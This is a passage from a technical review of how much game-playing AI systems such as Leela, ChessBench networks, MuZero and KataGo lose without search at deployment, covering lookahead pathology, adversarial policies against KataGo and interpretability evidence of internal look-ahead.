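Without search, Leela lost 566 Elo points when it played the policy's first choice and 440 when it compared next positions by value, which means expected scores of 4% and 7% against Leela with 400 simulations. AlphaZero lost 693 and 478 points with the same two methods. Comparing next positions was clearly the stronger method, but it includes one step of lookahead. In this set-up it also saved no time, because Leela evaluated the next positions one at a time, which took as long as the whole search. Evaluating them together would presumably have been much faster.

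The 270M network's teacher was Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move. The network was 412 Elo points weaker than this teacher, an amortization gap that corresponds to an expected score of 8.5% against it. Running Stockfish this way wastes time, because it spends as long on hopeless moves as on good ones. Stockfish was another 224 points stronger when its own search divided about the same total time among the moves.

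Puzzle scores make the loss in playing strength look smaller than it is. The 270M network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle tests only a few moves in a position where there is a strong move to find, while a game requires the network to play dozens of moves without a serious mistake.

### The gap depends on the size of the search

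Four hundred simulations is a small search, and a larger one would widen the gap. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested one network of 6.3 million parameters at several search budgets against Stockfish 13. The rating scale differs from ChessBench's, so only the rating differences between budgets matter here.

| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
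| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Half of the total gain came from the first 100 simulations, so an operator who can't run a full search may still gain a lot from a small one.

The quality of the network matters too. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents chess networks that follow written instructions about playing style, also tested another program, ChessLFM. Search raised ChessLFM's rating from 1,687 to 2,001 but took 30 times as long per move. Two of the CHSM8 networks, using a single evaluation, were still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search.

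### Humans and bots on Lichess

The 270M network reached a rating of 2,895 on Lichess in fast ("blitz") games against people, but only 2,299 in games that were almost all against bots. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups are almost separate pools, and the same rating can mean different strengths in each. The 596-point difference, which is larger than Leela's loss from giving up search, is therefore not really measured on a single scale. Ratings of these networks also shift with the opponents in other tests. In the CHSM8 tests against Stockfish, the 270M network was rated 2,505 and the 136M network 2,584, although the smaller network had been 40 points weaker in the DeepMind tournament.

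People and bots also play differently. People tend to resign lost games, while bots play on, which gives the network more chances to spoil a win. Chess masters who reviewed the games described the network's style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices for long-term pressure. Human opponents often failed to find the right defence, while engines are good at calculating it. According to the masters, when the network lost to a bot, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder.

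The DeepMind team did not measure how much each of these explanations contributes, so the 596 points are a poor estimate of how much strength is lost without search. They also called a rating of 2,895 "grandmaster level". *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that term because Lichess ratings run well above those from over-the-board tournaments and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. The network would probably do worse in slow games, which give human opponents time to calculate.

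### Training targets, depth and a slower teacher

The DeepMind team also compared three training targets, using networks of 9 million parameters. One network learned action values, another learned state values, and a third learned only which move Stockfish ranked best. The ratings below are relative to the third network.

| Training target | Same 1 million games | Same number of examples (40 million) |
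|---|---|---|
| Action values | +492 | +252 |
| State values | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

In the first comparison, the action-value player had much more training data, because each position supplies about 30 action values but only one state value. Once the amounts of data were equal, the two players were equally strong, even though the state-value player generates the actual next positions before choosing and the action-value player has to anticipate them. Generating those positions seems to have added little playing strength here.

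Learning only the best move lowered playing strength by about 250 points, even with equal data. The team suspects this is because the label contains nothing about how the other moves compare, and that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. The Hex experiments with expert iteration are consistent with this, although training on each move's share of search visits gained only 50 points there.

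Depth matters because a network has a fixed number of sequential steps in which to do whatever replaces search. The experiment varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters constant, so the deeper networks were narrower. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with sixteen and 80% with thirty-two. The unexpected dip at four layers may just be the result of a bad training run. Adding layers beyond eight improved accuracy very little at this size, though a larger network might make better use of the extra depth.

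A stronger teacher did not help. When Stockfish, the teacher, had 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50, the student solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%. The student network was evidently the bottleneck at this small size. Larger networks played better, but with diminishing returns. In the main tournament, going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling that to 270 million added another 40.

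The choice of positions had a much larger effect. The team had removed duplicates from the training data. When they instead sampled positions as often as they occur in real games, which favours common openings, puzzle accuracy fell from 83% to 50%.

### Repetition and drifting in won positions

Two weaknesses of the ChessBench networks look like failures to plan, but missing search is only part of the explanation.

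A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The networks receive only the current position as input, so they can repeat moves and draw a game they are winning. The team added a check that resets a move's winning chance to 50% if it would complete the third repetition. This needs a record of the game but no search. Search without that record could detect repetitions only among the positions it generates, and would miss those that involve positions already played. Even with the check, the team notes, the program can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

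The other weakness appears when the network is winning easily. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the team turned all such reports into a winning chance of 100%. The highest of the 128 bins also covers every position with an advantage of more than about 13 pawns (a queen is worth roughly nine). When several moves fall into that bin, the network's estimates give little basis for choosing one that makes progress. In one game it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. That still wins, but the network may switch to a different line on the next move, and every extra move is another chance to blunder. Some of these games ended in draws or even losses.

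Much of the delay in finishing won games comes from the labels. If the labels distinguished a mate in three from a mate in five, even a network without search could learn to prefer the shorter one. A program with search can have the same problem if it counts all wins as equal. Braun's program used search and still discounted distant wins, both in the search and in the training targets, to encourage faster finishes, though it is unclear how much this helped. Search still helps, because a program that has found a complete line to checkmate can follow it.

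The DeepMind team's remedy was to let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rates them all above 99% and Stockfish agrees. Because the program uses some search in play, its Lichess results probably overstate the network's strength somewhat.

The tactical blunders are better evidence of how much strength is lost without search. Miłosz and colleagues tested Chessformer, a recent Leela network that also receives the previous seven positions, on puzzles with a forced checkmate. They counted any move that kept the checkmate forced as correct. Playing the policy's first choice, the network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Neither missing history nor coarse value bins can explain this decline. It is only partly due to longer puzzles offering more chances to go wrong. If the network handled the last four moves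 of a mate in five as well as it handles mates in four, a 58.0% score would mean it got the first move wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Trading training for search

More training can make up for less search, and Jones measured this tradeoff in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and played the snapshots against each other. Their Elo ratings are set relative to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards this small. In the range where more compute still helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points.

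Jones then took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search in play from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed in play for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to a single position per move, which is network-only play. At that rate, cutting the compute per move by a factor of 64 takes about 34 times as much training. The extra training can be worthwhile for a program that plays a great many games.

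Jones had expected a given gain in strength to take much less compute in play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thought the key difference was that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network across all of them. The steady exchange rate may be partly due to the game. Hex has very simple rules, and on a 9×9 board the best networks with search were about as good as perfect play after three hours of training on one graphics card. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites later work in which Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports the idea that strength grows predictably with training, but not the particular rate of ten to fifteen. The rate could be quite different in chess, where even the best networks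 are far from perfect play.

### Positions unlike the training data

All these comparisons use ordinary games, which resemble the training data. Chess960 tests the network on less familiar positions, because it keeps the rules and aim of chess but shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start. Against bots on Lichess, the 9M ChessBench network was rated 2,054 in standard chess and 1,539 in Chess960.

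In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270M-parameter network to imitate Stockfish's best moves, after removing every position with an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. They also let the network propose illegal moves to test whether it had learned the rules.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
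|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% |
| Games with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 23% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2% |

The model's ability to follow the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose good moves. On the invented boards, it matched Stockfish's move 2% of the time. Matching Stockfish is a harsh test in starting positions, where many moves are about equally good, but that hardly explains such a low rate.

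Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play full games against Stockfish at five weakened settings. Against the second-weakest, its expected score was 77% in standard chess and 47% in Chess960. Stockfish calculates its moves afresh in both games, so shuffling the starting pieces barely weakens it. On Lichess, however, the network's ratings in the two games were almost the same (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose their memorised openings in Chess960, so the rating may have stayed level because both sides played worse.

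The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. It won 107 of its 500 games but finished last, behind even the weakest engine. Horde also changes how Black wins, so the result does not isolate the effect of the unfamiliar board.

### The strongest networks without search

Later networks have surpassed ChessBench's networks with far less compute. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) introduced the first version of Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate on a chessboard, where a bishop's diagonal can closely connect opposite corners. It learned from 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design by letting these relations change with the position.

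Both studies set the 270M ChessBench network at 2,299, so the ratings are roughly comparable. Compute is in billions of arithmetic operations per move.

| Network | Way of choosing | Elo | Compute per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench 270M | Action values | 2,299 | 427 |
| Chessformer 2024 | Policy | 2,347 | 12.8 |
| Chessformer 2024 | Next positions by value | 2,385 | 256 |
| Chessformer 2026 | Policy | 2,374 | 7.6 |
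| Chessformer 2026 | Next positions by value | 2,466 | 152 |

The best of these, rated 2,466, is about level with AlphaZero using 400 simulations in the DeepMind tournament. Leela's older network with 400 simulations is rated almost 400 points higher, so the strongest player without tree search has an expected score of about 10% against it.

A better network also makes the search stronger. Replacing an older convolutional network with the 2026 Chessformer raised the full Leela engine by more than 100 points, and Leela went on to beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Without search, the same change added 278 points for policy play and 298 for value play. These larger gains may mean that the gap between play with and without search is narrowing as networks improve, but the gains aren't strictly comparable because top engines draw many of their games against each other, which compresses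 the differences between them.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the 2026 Chessformer for play without search. They had it play against itself using the policy alone and trained it on the outcomes for 2,000 steps, to correct for drift into positions that are rare in games played with search. The best version gained 17 ± 8 points, but the true gain is probably smaller because they picked that version from many variants. Drift therefore seems to explain little of the strength lost without search, unless much longer training would have produced a larger gain.

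Another copy, trained directly on puzzle solutions for comparison, solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points.

The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of the puzzle positions, and one of the versions retrained through self-play got 1,595 of these right. The correct move was the original network's second choice in 71% of its errors. In 390 positions, however, the original network gave the correct move a probability below 5%, and the retrained version solved none of them. Tree search can still find such a move if it runs long enough, because its selection formula eventually leads it to try moves with a low policy probability.

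## When search at deployment adds little or does harm

Chess and Go are well suited to search because the program knows the exact rules, a single reply can decide the game, and the opponent is looking for that reply. In many other tasks, the program has to learn its model, and most individual decisions matter less. Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero on a mix of tasks and found that search was very useful in training but, in most tasks, added little at deployment.

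### Eight tasks for MuZero

The experiments used two Atari games (Hero and Ms. Pacman), a toy version of Ms. Pacman called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three simulated control problems. The program has to make an animal run in Cheetah, make a human figure stand up in Humanoid, and swing a double pendulum upright and balance it in Acrobot. MuZero ran between 10 and 150 simulations per decision, depending on the task.

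In training, MuZero uses search both to compute its policy targets and to choose its actions. The team trained variants that used search for one of these purposes, both, or neither, and scored them from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (full MuZero). A variant that looked only one step ahead to compute its targets, and never searched when acting, had a median score of 46.7%. Adding full search for the targets alone raised the median to 68.5%, and adding search for the training actions alone raised it to 66.7%. With both, the median was 90.3%, although these agents ran no search at evaluation. Full MuZero, which also searches at evaluation, scores 100% by definition, so about four fifths of its gain over the one-step variant came from search during training.

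The medians hide large differences between tasks. None of the variants in this table searched at evaluation.

| Task | Search for targets | Search for training actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
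| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |

Only Acrobot and Go strongly needed search at evaluation. In Go, full MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, while the variant without search at evaluation won 40%. In Sokoban, removing search raised the share of puzzles left unsolved from 3% to 15%, which would matter a great deal if each failure had serious consequences, although the loss looks mild at 88.1%. Some of these losses may have occurred because the agents without search sampled each action from the policy's probabilities, so they sometimes took actions to which the policy gave a low probability.

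Deep search was often unnecessary in training too. Policies trained with the tree limited to two steps were still reasonable even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in both. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the policy worse. Using very large numbers of simulations in training also hurt performance in many of the tasks.

The team then took fully trained MuZero agents and changed only the amount of search at evaluation, in every task except Go. Turning search off lowered scores by 7.4 percentage points. Increasing search to 625 simulations also left the agents a median of 4.7 points below their normal score, perhaps because errors in the learned model build up over longer sequences. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator removed those errors, but the median gain from more search was still only about 2 points. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than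 doubled at 625 simulations. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the simulator contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

### Searching moves the policy avoids

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy network and chose the action with the highest value found. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, even when the search used the real simulator and the value network was its only learned part.

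Sokoban has five actions, so a breadth-first search with five simulations only compares the next positions by value. This search did much worse than the policy alone, probably because the value network was trained mostly on positions the policy reaches. Its estimates may be badly wrong for positions that follow actions the policy almost never takes.

In chess, by contrast, choosing moves by comparing the values of the next positions produced stronger play than taking the policy's first choice. This may be because a bad chess move often loses a piece or the game, while a wasted step in Sokoban may only delay the solution by the time it takes to step back. When the true values of actions differ that little, a small error in the value network can rank the actions in the wrong order.

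### Why the best-looking move disappoints

Choosing the move with the highest estimate also tends to select one that is overrated. Suppose all the available moves are equally good, and the value network's errors are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest estimate is then probably high because of a positive error. On average, the chosen move is overrated by about 0.12 with 5 moves, 0.20 with 30, and 0.32 with 1,000.

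This does no harm if the moves are equal. But if one move is better than all the others by 0.1, the program finds it 49% of the time among 5 moves and only 18% of the time among 30. A policy network that cuts 30 moves to 5 and keeps the best one therefore helps, even if it can't identify which of the 5 is best.

The effect is worse when the network is more accurate on familiar moves than on unfamiliar ones. If 5 familiar moves have errors of 0.02, 25 unfamiliar ones have errors of 0.2, and all 30 are equally good, the highest-rated familiar move is overrated by about 0.02 and the highest-rated unfamiliar one by about 0.39. Even if every unfamiliar move is 0.2 worse than the familiar ones, at least one will be rated above all the familiar moves about 97% of the time. Something like this probably happened to the breadth-first search.

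MCTS limits the effect of value errors in two ways. Its selection formula sends few simulations to moves with a low policy probability, and it averages the leaf values instead of taking the maximum. Averaging 25 independent errors reduces their typical size to a fifth. Averaging doesn't help much if the network's estimates are wrong for a whole type of position, because all the leaves below a move may then share the same error.

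### A model that works near its own policy

MuZero's learned model has the same weakness as its value network. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They had the model predict the total reward for every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) from a given state, then compared the predictions with the real environment's rewards. The errors were larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to take. Predictions also got worse over longer horizons, even for MuZero's own behaviour.

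In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model from early in training was poor at predicting how well the same agent's later, better policies would perform. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot identify a much better policy if the model predicts the wrong reward for it.

He and colleagues then measured the effect on planning. They removed the value network from the search and estimated each leaf's value by playing randomly from it inside the model, so that the results would depend mainly on the model. Without guidance from the policy network, search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search with the real environment. With the policy's guidance and enough simulations, search with the learned model beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

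Experiments in Cart Pole confirmed that the policy kept the search on sequences where the model's errors were smaller. The policy network therefore saves simulations and keeps the search away from places where the model is unreliable. But this also means the search rarely finds anything very different from what the policy would have done alone.

Random play at the leaves is a harsh test of search. MuZero's normal search, which uses its value network, did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training in all three tasks. Hamrick and colleagues found smaller gains in most of their tasks. The two results are hard to compare because the tasks and training set-ups differ, but search may add more when the policy is still far from its best.

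### Search in unfamiliar mazes

One argument for keeping search at deployment is that it might help in situations that did not come up in training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placing them in new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator, and the others had a hand-made layout.

Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator worked better, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But scores still levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the test mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations even though the model was perfect. The remaining errors came from the policy and value networks.

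An accurate model can make up for a modest distribution shift, but the search still depends on networks trained under different conditions. Hamrick and colleagues point out that search won't generalise to a new situation if the policy and value networks it uses don't, and that if they do, it is unclear how much the model is needed. They tested new layouts with the same rewards, so their results don't show how well search works when the rewards change.

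### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Beal and Nau found that in some games, programs make worse decisions when they search deeper, an effect known as lookahead pathology.

A simple calculation shows how lookahead can increase errors. Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move, and the evaluation misjudges 10% of positions at random. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. A program that looks one move ahead recognises a lost position only if it judges both of those positions correctly, so it misjudges 19% of lost positions. It misjudges only 7% of won positions, partly because a second winning move can make up for a mistake about the first. If the outcomes of neighbouring positions are unrelated and 62% of positions are won (the share that stays the same at every level), the overall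 error rate rises from 10% to 11.7% after one step of lookahead, 14.1% after two and 16.0% after three.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that deeper search can lead to worse moves in a playable game. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. The players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half, and the last remaining square decides the winner. Counting the ones on the board is a sensible evaluation, and it becomes much more accurate near the end. Even so, in longer games a deeper search was often less likely to find the right move, unless it reached positions near the end of the game.

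The outcomes of neighbouring positions are unrelated in this game, but in chess most moves leave most of the board unchanged, so a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) report in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that artificial games with this kind of similarity between neighbouring positions showed no pathology under ordinary minimax search. They also summarise a later study by Nau and colleagues, who found the pathology strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbours, and an evaluation that can take only a few distinct values. The pathology was uncommon in real games, though it appeared in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

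Deeper search also works better if some games end early. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) compared an evaluation that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree with one that recognised them at various depths. Deeper search made play worse with the first evaluation but not with the second. A win that the search can confirm is free of evaluation error, so the search has some reliable values to use.

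The same effect can occur in single-player games. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* reports that Bulitko had earlier found it when a neural network evaluated positions in the eight-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order.

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that more search can also make MCTS's decisions worse. In their artificial games, a player in a winning position always has one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with a fixed probability. When that probability was 100%, MCTS made worse decisions with more simulations at every setting they tried. At 50%, the effect almost disappeared. They also proved that the effect can occur even with perfect evaluations if the search spreads its simulations evenly enough. Deep in the tree, the share of won positions is then almost the same below a good move as below a bad one, so MCTS can no longer distinguish the moves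 by their average values.

Chess often leaves just as little room for error. In 40–50% of the positions Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than nine tenths of the alternative moves changed the result, according to Stockfish. Yet Braun's chess program was still gaining strength at 100,000 simulations per move, and *Research Re* (2024) cites several studies of game programs in which deeper search was associated with better play. Nguyen and Ramanujan's version of MCTS had no policy network. In a chess program, the policy concentrates the search on a few plausible moves, which probably prevents the even spread across moves that caused the problem.

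### KataGo's blind spot

Go programs also get stronger with more search, at least in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how these programs cope with an opponent looking for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could query KataGo's network during training, but in the games they only placed stones or passed like any other player.

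"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes two attackers trained to beat KataGo. The first won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. The second attacker, trained against the protected version, lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attacker. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the standard version still lost 97% of its games.

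More search helped KataGo, which lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move and 72% of 50 with 10 million. With so few games, each figure is uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, but a human expert who studied its games learned its strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

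Search is a weak defence here because the same network evaluates the leaves. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A search therefore has to reach the capture, or come very close to it, before any leaf value reflects the danger.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, then added positions from this attack to a small part of the program's practice games, at first 0.08% of them. After several months, the network without any search beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The added training helped far more against this one opponent than running 10 million simulations per move had.

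After Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, it began to win again despite the repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and also trained their own defended version, in nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The table gives the attackers' win rates at two search budgets for KataGo. Each row has a different attacker, so the rows don't measure progress from one network to the next.

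| KataGo network | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

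More search reduced the losses in every row, but by very different amounts. Eight times as much search almost eliminated them in the last row, while sixteen times as much still left KataGo losing 42% of its games in the row above. All the attackers in the table needed far less compute to train than the networks they beat.

Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a vision transformer, to test whether the convolutional networks in earlier programs caused the weakness. A newly trained attacker beat it in 78% of games when the program ran 65,536 simulations per move, again by capturing a ring of its stones.

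Another of their attackers exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo ran 512 simulations, but much less often when KataGo searched more. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the project, Wu explains that this mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so search can find it fairly easily. Rings of stones are harder because they come in a huge number of variations and rarely occur in KataGo's games against itself, so the network has had little chance to learn to judge them.

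Search can correct an error in the network if the consequences appear within the part of the tree it explores. If they appear later, the error also affects the network's evaluations of the leaves, and the search mostly confirms it. Amateur players can easily avoid losing the ring, so the difficulty lies in what the network has learned, not in the position.

### Choosing which decisions to search

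Search at deployment is easiest to justify when the model is accurate, the policy alone is clearly weaker than the search, and a single mistake can do serious damage. Go meets all three conditions, while Hero meets at most two, and its agents scored as well without search. An operator can check whether search helps by running the same network on the real task at several search budgets, including some larger than planned, because more search may make the results worse.

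Even where search is useful on average, most decisions may not need it. A search is worth running only if it might change the decision, and if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of the computation and the delay. For two moves this is easy to work out. Let *d* be the difference between their estimated values and σ the standard deviation of the error in that difference. If the search revealed the true difference, the expected gain would be

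gain = σ · φ(*d*/σ) − *d* · (1 − Φ(*d*/σ))

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to that point. With σ at 0.1 and a difference of 0.02, the expected gain is 0.03. With a difference of 0.3 it is 0.00004, about 800 times less. A real search only reduces the uncertainty, so the actual gains would be smaller, but spending the same number of simulations on both decisions would clearly be wasteful.

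The simplest adaptive method uses the move probabilities the network has already produced. The program plays the policy's first choice if its probability is high, and otherwise runs a search. A search can also stop early. If the program always plays the move with the most visits, and after 600 of 800 simulations the leading move has 450 visits and the runner-up 100, the remaining 200 cannot change the choice of move, so stopping there saves a quarter of the work.

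Other methods set the length of each search, as the small network in Muppidi and colleagues' system does. Some planners for real-time control keep planning only while the expected improvement in the plan outweighs the delay, and then act.

All of these methods depend on the program estimating its uncertainty accurately. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win for most of the games it lost to the ring attack, so a rule that reduced search in apparently won positions would have reduced it when the program was in danger. Running a full search on a random sample of confident decisions would catch some errors of this kind. It would have caught few of KataGo's, because KataGo already ran thousands of simulations on every move and still lost nearly every game.

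## Look-ahead that survives inside the network

The network may still look ahead internally after the tree search is turned off. A chess transformer passes each position through a dozen or more layers to produce a move. Early layers could work out a likely continuation, and later layers could use it to choose a move. Training may encourage this, because a network that imitates a search has to reproduce moves that the search found by looking ahead.

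### What would count as internal look-ahead

Good moves alone don't show whether a network looks ahead. In a knight fork, for example, a knight attacks two pieces at once, and the position has a recognisable shape. A network could learn that the forking move is usually good in such positions without representing anything that happens afterwards. It would play the same move as a network that had worked out the opponent's reply and the capture that follows.

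To show that a network looks ahead internally, researchers must show that its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) represent future moves, and that changing this representation changes the move it chooses. The second test is needed because the network may represent a future move without using it to make its choice. Damage to almost any part of a network can alter its output, so researchers must also show that the effect is specific to the part that represents the future move.

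Look-ahead in this sense is less than search. A search compares several lines of play, while a network might follow only one.

### A future move in Leela's activations

Leela's transformer suits this kind of study because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, attention heads copy information between squares, and then a feed-forward step processes each square separately. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a 15-layer version of the policy network without tree search.

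Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that simple pattern recognition was unlikely to solve. Out of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that a far smaller network did poorly on, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's moves separately, so the checkmate is the third move.

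Their main test, activation patching, needs a second version of each puzzle in which one small change, such as an extra pawn, spoils the winning move but barely affects the smaller network's output. The researchers run Leela on both versions and save the activations. They then rerun it on the original, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the correct move drops a lot, that square held information the network needed.

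Substituting the activations on the third move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most damaging substitution reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50% only to 37%. The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the first move's destination mattered most in late layers.

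This suggests that information travels from the third move's square to the first move's. One head in layer 12 appears to carry some of it. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information passes between them. Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that links the third move's destination to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the information probably has other routes too.

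Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information leaving that move's destination, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same information in the heads for other piece types had little effect. These heads therefore seem to help the network work out what the piece could do from its new square.

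Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network reached only 15%, so the probe was not computing the move's destination by itself.

These results are good evidence that Leela's network looks ahead in some tactical positions. They provide little evidence about quiet positions, where a player may not need to calculate. The effects were also weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The network had learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, so its look-ahead may have developed as a way of reproducing their results.

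### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. A probe identified the seventh move's destination more often from the trained network than from a random one, but its accuracy was low. This is consistent with the finding by Miłosz and colleagues that their Leela network missed longer forced checkmates more often.

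How much a future move mattered depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer-12 head was important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the player then moved somewhere else. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect. The layer-12 head also mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in that layer had more effect in other lines.

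Yet the mechanisms do not seem tied to a particular move number. When the same pattern of captures occurred later in a line, the layer-12 head appeared to carry information back from the fifth move as well. A network that had memorised each type of combination separately would be less likely to reuse one mechanism this way.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disrupting the square of one first move made the other more likely, as expected. But disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely too. The later part of one line therefore affects the choice between them, which is closer to search than anything in the earlier study. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing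 Transformer*, also report parallel reasoning in Leela's network, after replacing its attention and feed-forward components with versions that are easier to interpret.

Cruz concedes that the tests can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The distinction may be partly a matter of degree. A network meets the definition of internal look-ahead if it recognises a familiar combination, represents its later moves and uses them to choose the first move, even if it could not work out an unfamiliar combination. Experiments on positions very unlike the training data would help distinguish the two, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz ran them.

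### Planning without a search to imitate

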